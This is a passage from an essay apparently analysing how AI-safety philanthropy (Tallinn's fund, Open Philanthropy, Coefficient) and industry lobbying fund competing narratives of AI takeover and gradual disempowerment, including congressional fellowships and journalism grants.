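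The Transformative AI Fund, which is replacing the Long-Term Future Fund, has come to a similar view. It argues that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to American philanthropy and that the field has too few organisations to use the money. The old fund is closing after making more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in all, a tenth of what Coefficient committed in August 2026. The new fund's main purpose includes "post-AGI governance", meaning how society would govern itself once AI can do most human work. That gives people working on gradual disempowerment a clear place to apply, but the fund started with only about $1 million and expects most grants to be under $150,000.

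Coefficient has also begun to fund work on a wider range of AI's effects. In June 2026 it offered $10 million to $30 million for research and policy work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries (Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026)). This is at most 3% of its expected AI safety spending for the year, but it fits the view that worry about one AI risk leads to interest in others.

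The clearest case of a takeover warning helping to justify work against gradual erosion comes from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2026 it announced a competition, worth $2 million to $4 million, for research on improving human abilities, including intelligence. In explaining the competition, the fund quotes the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 and warns that AI "could entirely replace the human species". It then argues that enhanced humans could keep pace with AI "both economically and ecologically". The danger it wants to address is close to gradual disempowerment.

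Whether enhancement would work is another matter. Some people would probably get it long before others, which could make the concentration of power worse.

### Fellows in Congress

Funders also pay people who tell legislators and the public about AI, so money may affect which stories spread. In the best-known example, Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the report. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

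A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such placements, but Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics also feared that a focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner.

Blumenthal's examples of danger changed between his two hearings in 2023, but Lazzaro doesn't say when Blumenthal's fellow arrived or what the fellow worked on, so there isn't enough evidence to attribute the change to the appointment.

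The Horizon Institute for Public Service places many of these fellows. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. In the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* (2023), Horizon presents its purpose as the practical one of bringing people with technical knowledge into a government that struggles to keep up with new technology.

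Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, co-wrote the 2019 essay on structural risk, so he is less likely to have set out to promote a single story about rogue machines. Fellows and funders may have had other priorities.

### Scenarios, campaigns and journalism

The $2 million for the AI Futures Project is the clearest case of a donor paying for takeover stories. Most of this money can't have paid for writing *AI 2027*, though, because the scenario came out in April 2025, before Tallinn's fund announced its recommendations for that year. The scenario's success may have attracted the grant, which could now pay for more scenarios. In that case, the stories and the funding reinforce each other.

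The same round included $1,635,000 for the AI Policy Institute, which publishes opinion polls, $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety's political arm, and $516,000 for Encode, a campaign group founded by young people. It also included $468,000 for the Center for Humane Technology, best known for criticizing social media, and $170,000 for a Cornell laboratory that studies responsible AI. The donor evidently funds critics of present harms as well as takeover stories, but gave the larger sums to the groups closest to the safety field.

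Tallinn has a financial interest in AI too. He led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and the company's growth since then has presumably increased what he can give away. His grants to MIRI are hard to explain as an attempt to fund stories that make Anthropic's work seem important, since Soares and Yudkowsky want companies like Anthropic to stop building more powerful systems.

In one case, safety money helped the gradual-erosion story reach the public through journalism. Shaun Raviv, who wrote the CBS News article on gradual disempowerment in October 2026, is a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Tallinn's fund had recommended $783,000 for Tarbell in 2025, including $200,000 that depended on matching donations. CBS names Tarbell beside the byline as the source of Raviv's funding but does not say who funds Tarbell.

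Tallinn, who is worried about extinction, helped fund Tarbell, and a Tarbell fellow introduced a large audience to the gradual-erosion story. Someone who expected safety donors to promote only the takeover story would not have predicted that. Tallinn's grant was for general support and Tarbell has other donors, so the grant doesn't mean that he chose the subject.

### Spending by the industry

Technology companies have far more to spend on politics. In 2022, Lazzaro reports, federal lobbying cost five of them (Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Google) just under $69 million between them, almost six times what Good Ventures gave Horizon the following year. The figure covers all their lobbying, including on taxes and competition law, so they spent less on AI alone.

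The gap has probably widened since. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The three campaign groups that Tallinn's fund supported in 2025 received a total of $2.9 million. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) describes the firm as a key adviser to White House officials and Republican congressional aides, and says it favours minimal regulation.

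The industry isn't united, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A company can therefore fund warnings about AI while selling it, which critics who see extinction talk as marketing will find suspicious. But Anthropic's donation was at most a fifth of what its opponents had started with, and several of those opponents also profit from AI.

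Most of this political money isn't spent promoting one story of AI risk over another. A campaign against regulation can use the same advertisements to block a law on biased hiring software and a law on dangerous models. If it succeeds, people worried about takeover and people worried about gradual erosion will both have less influence, however foundations divide their grants.
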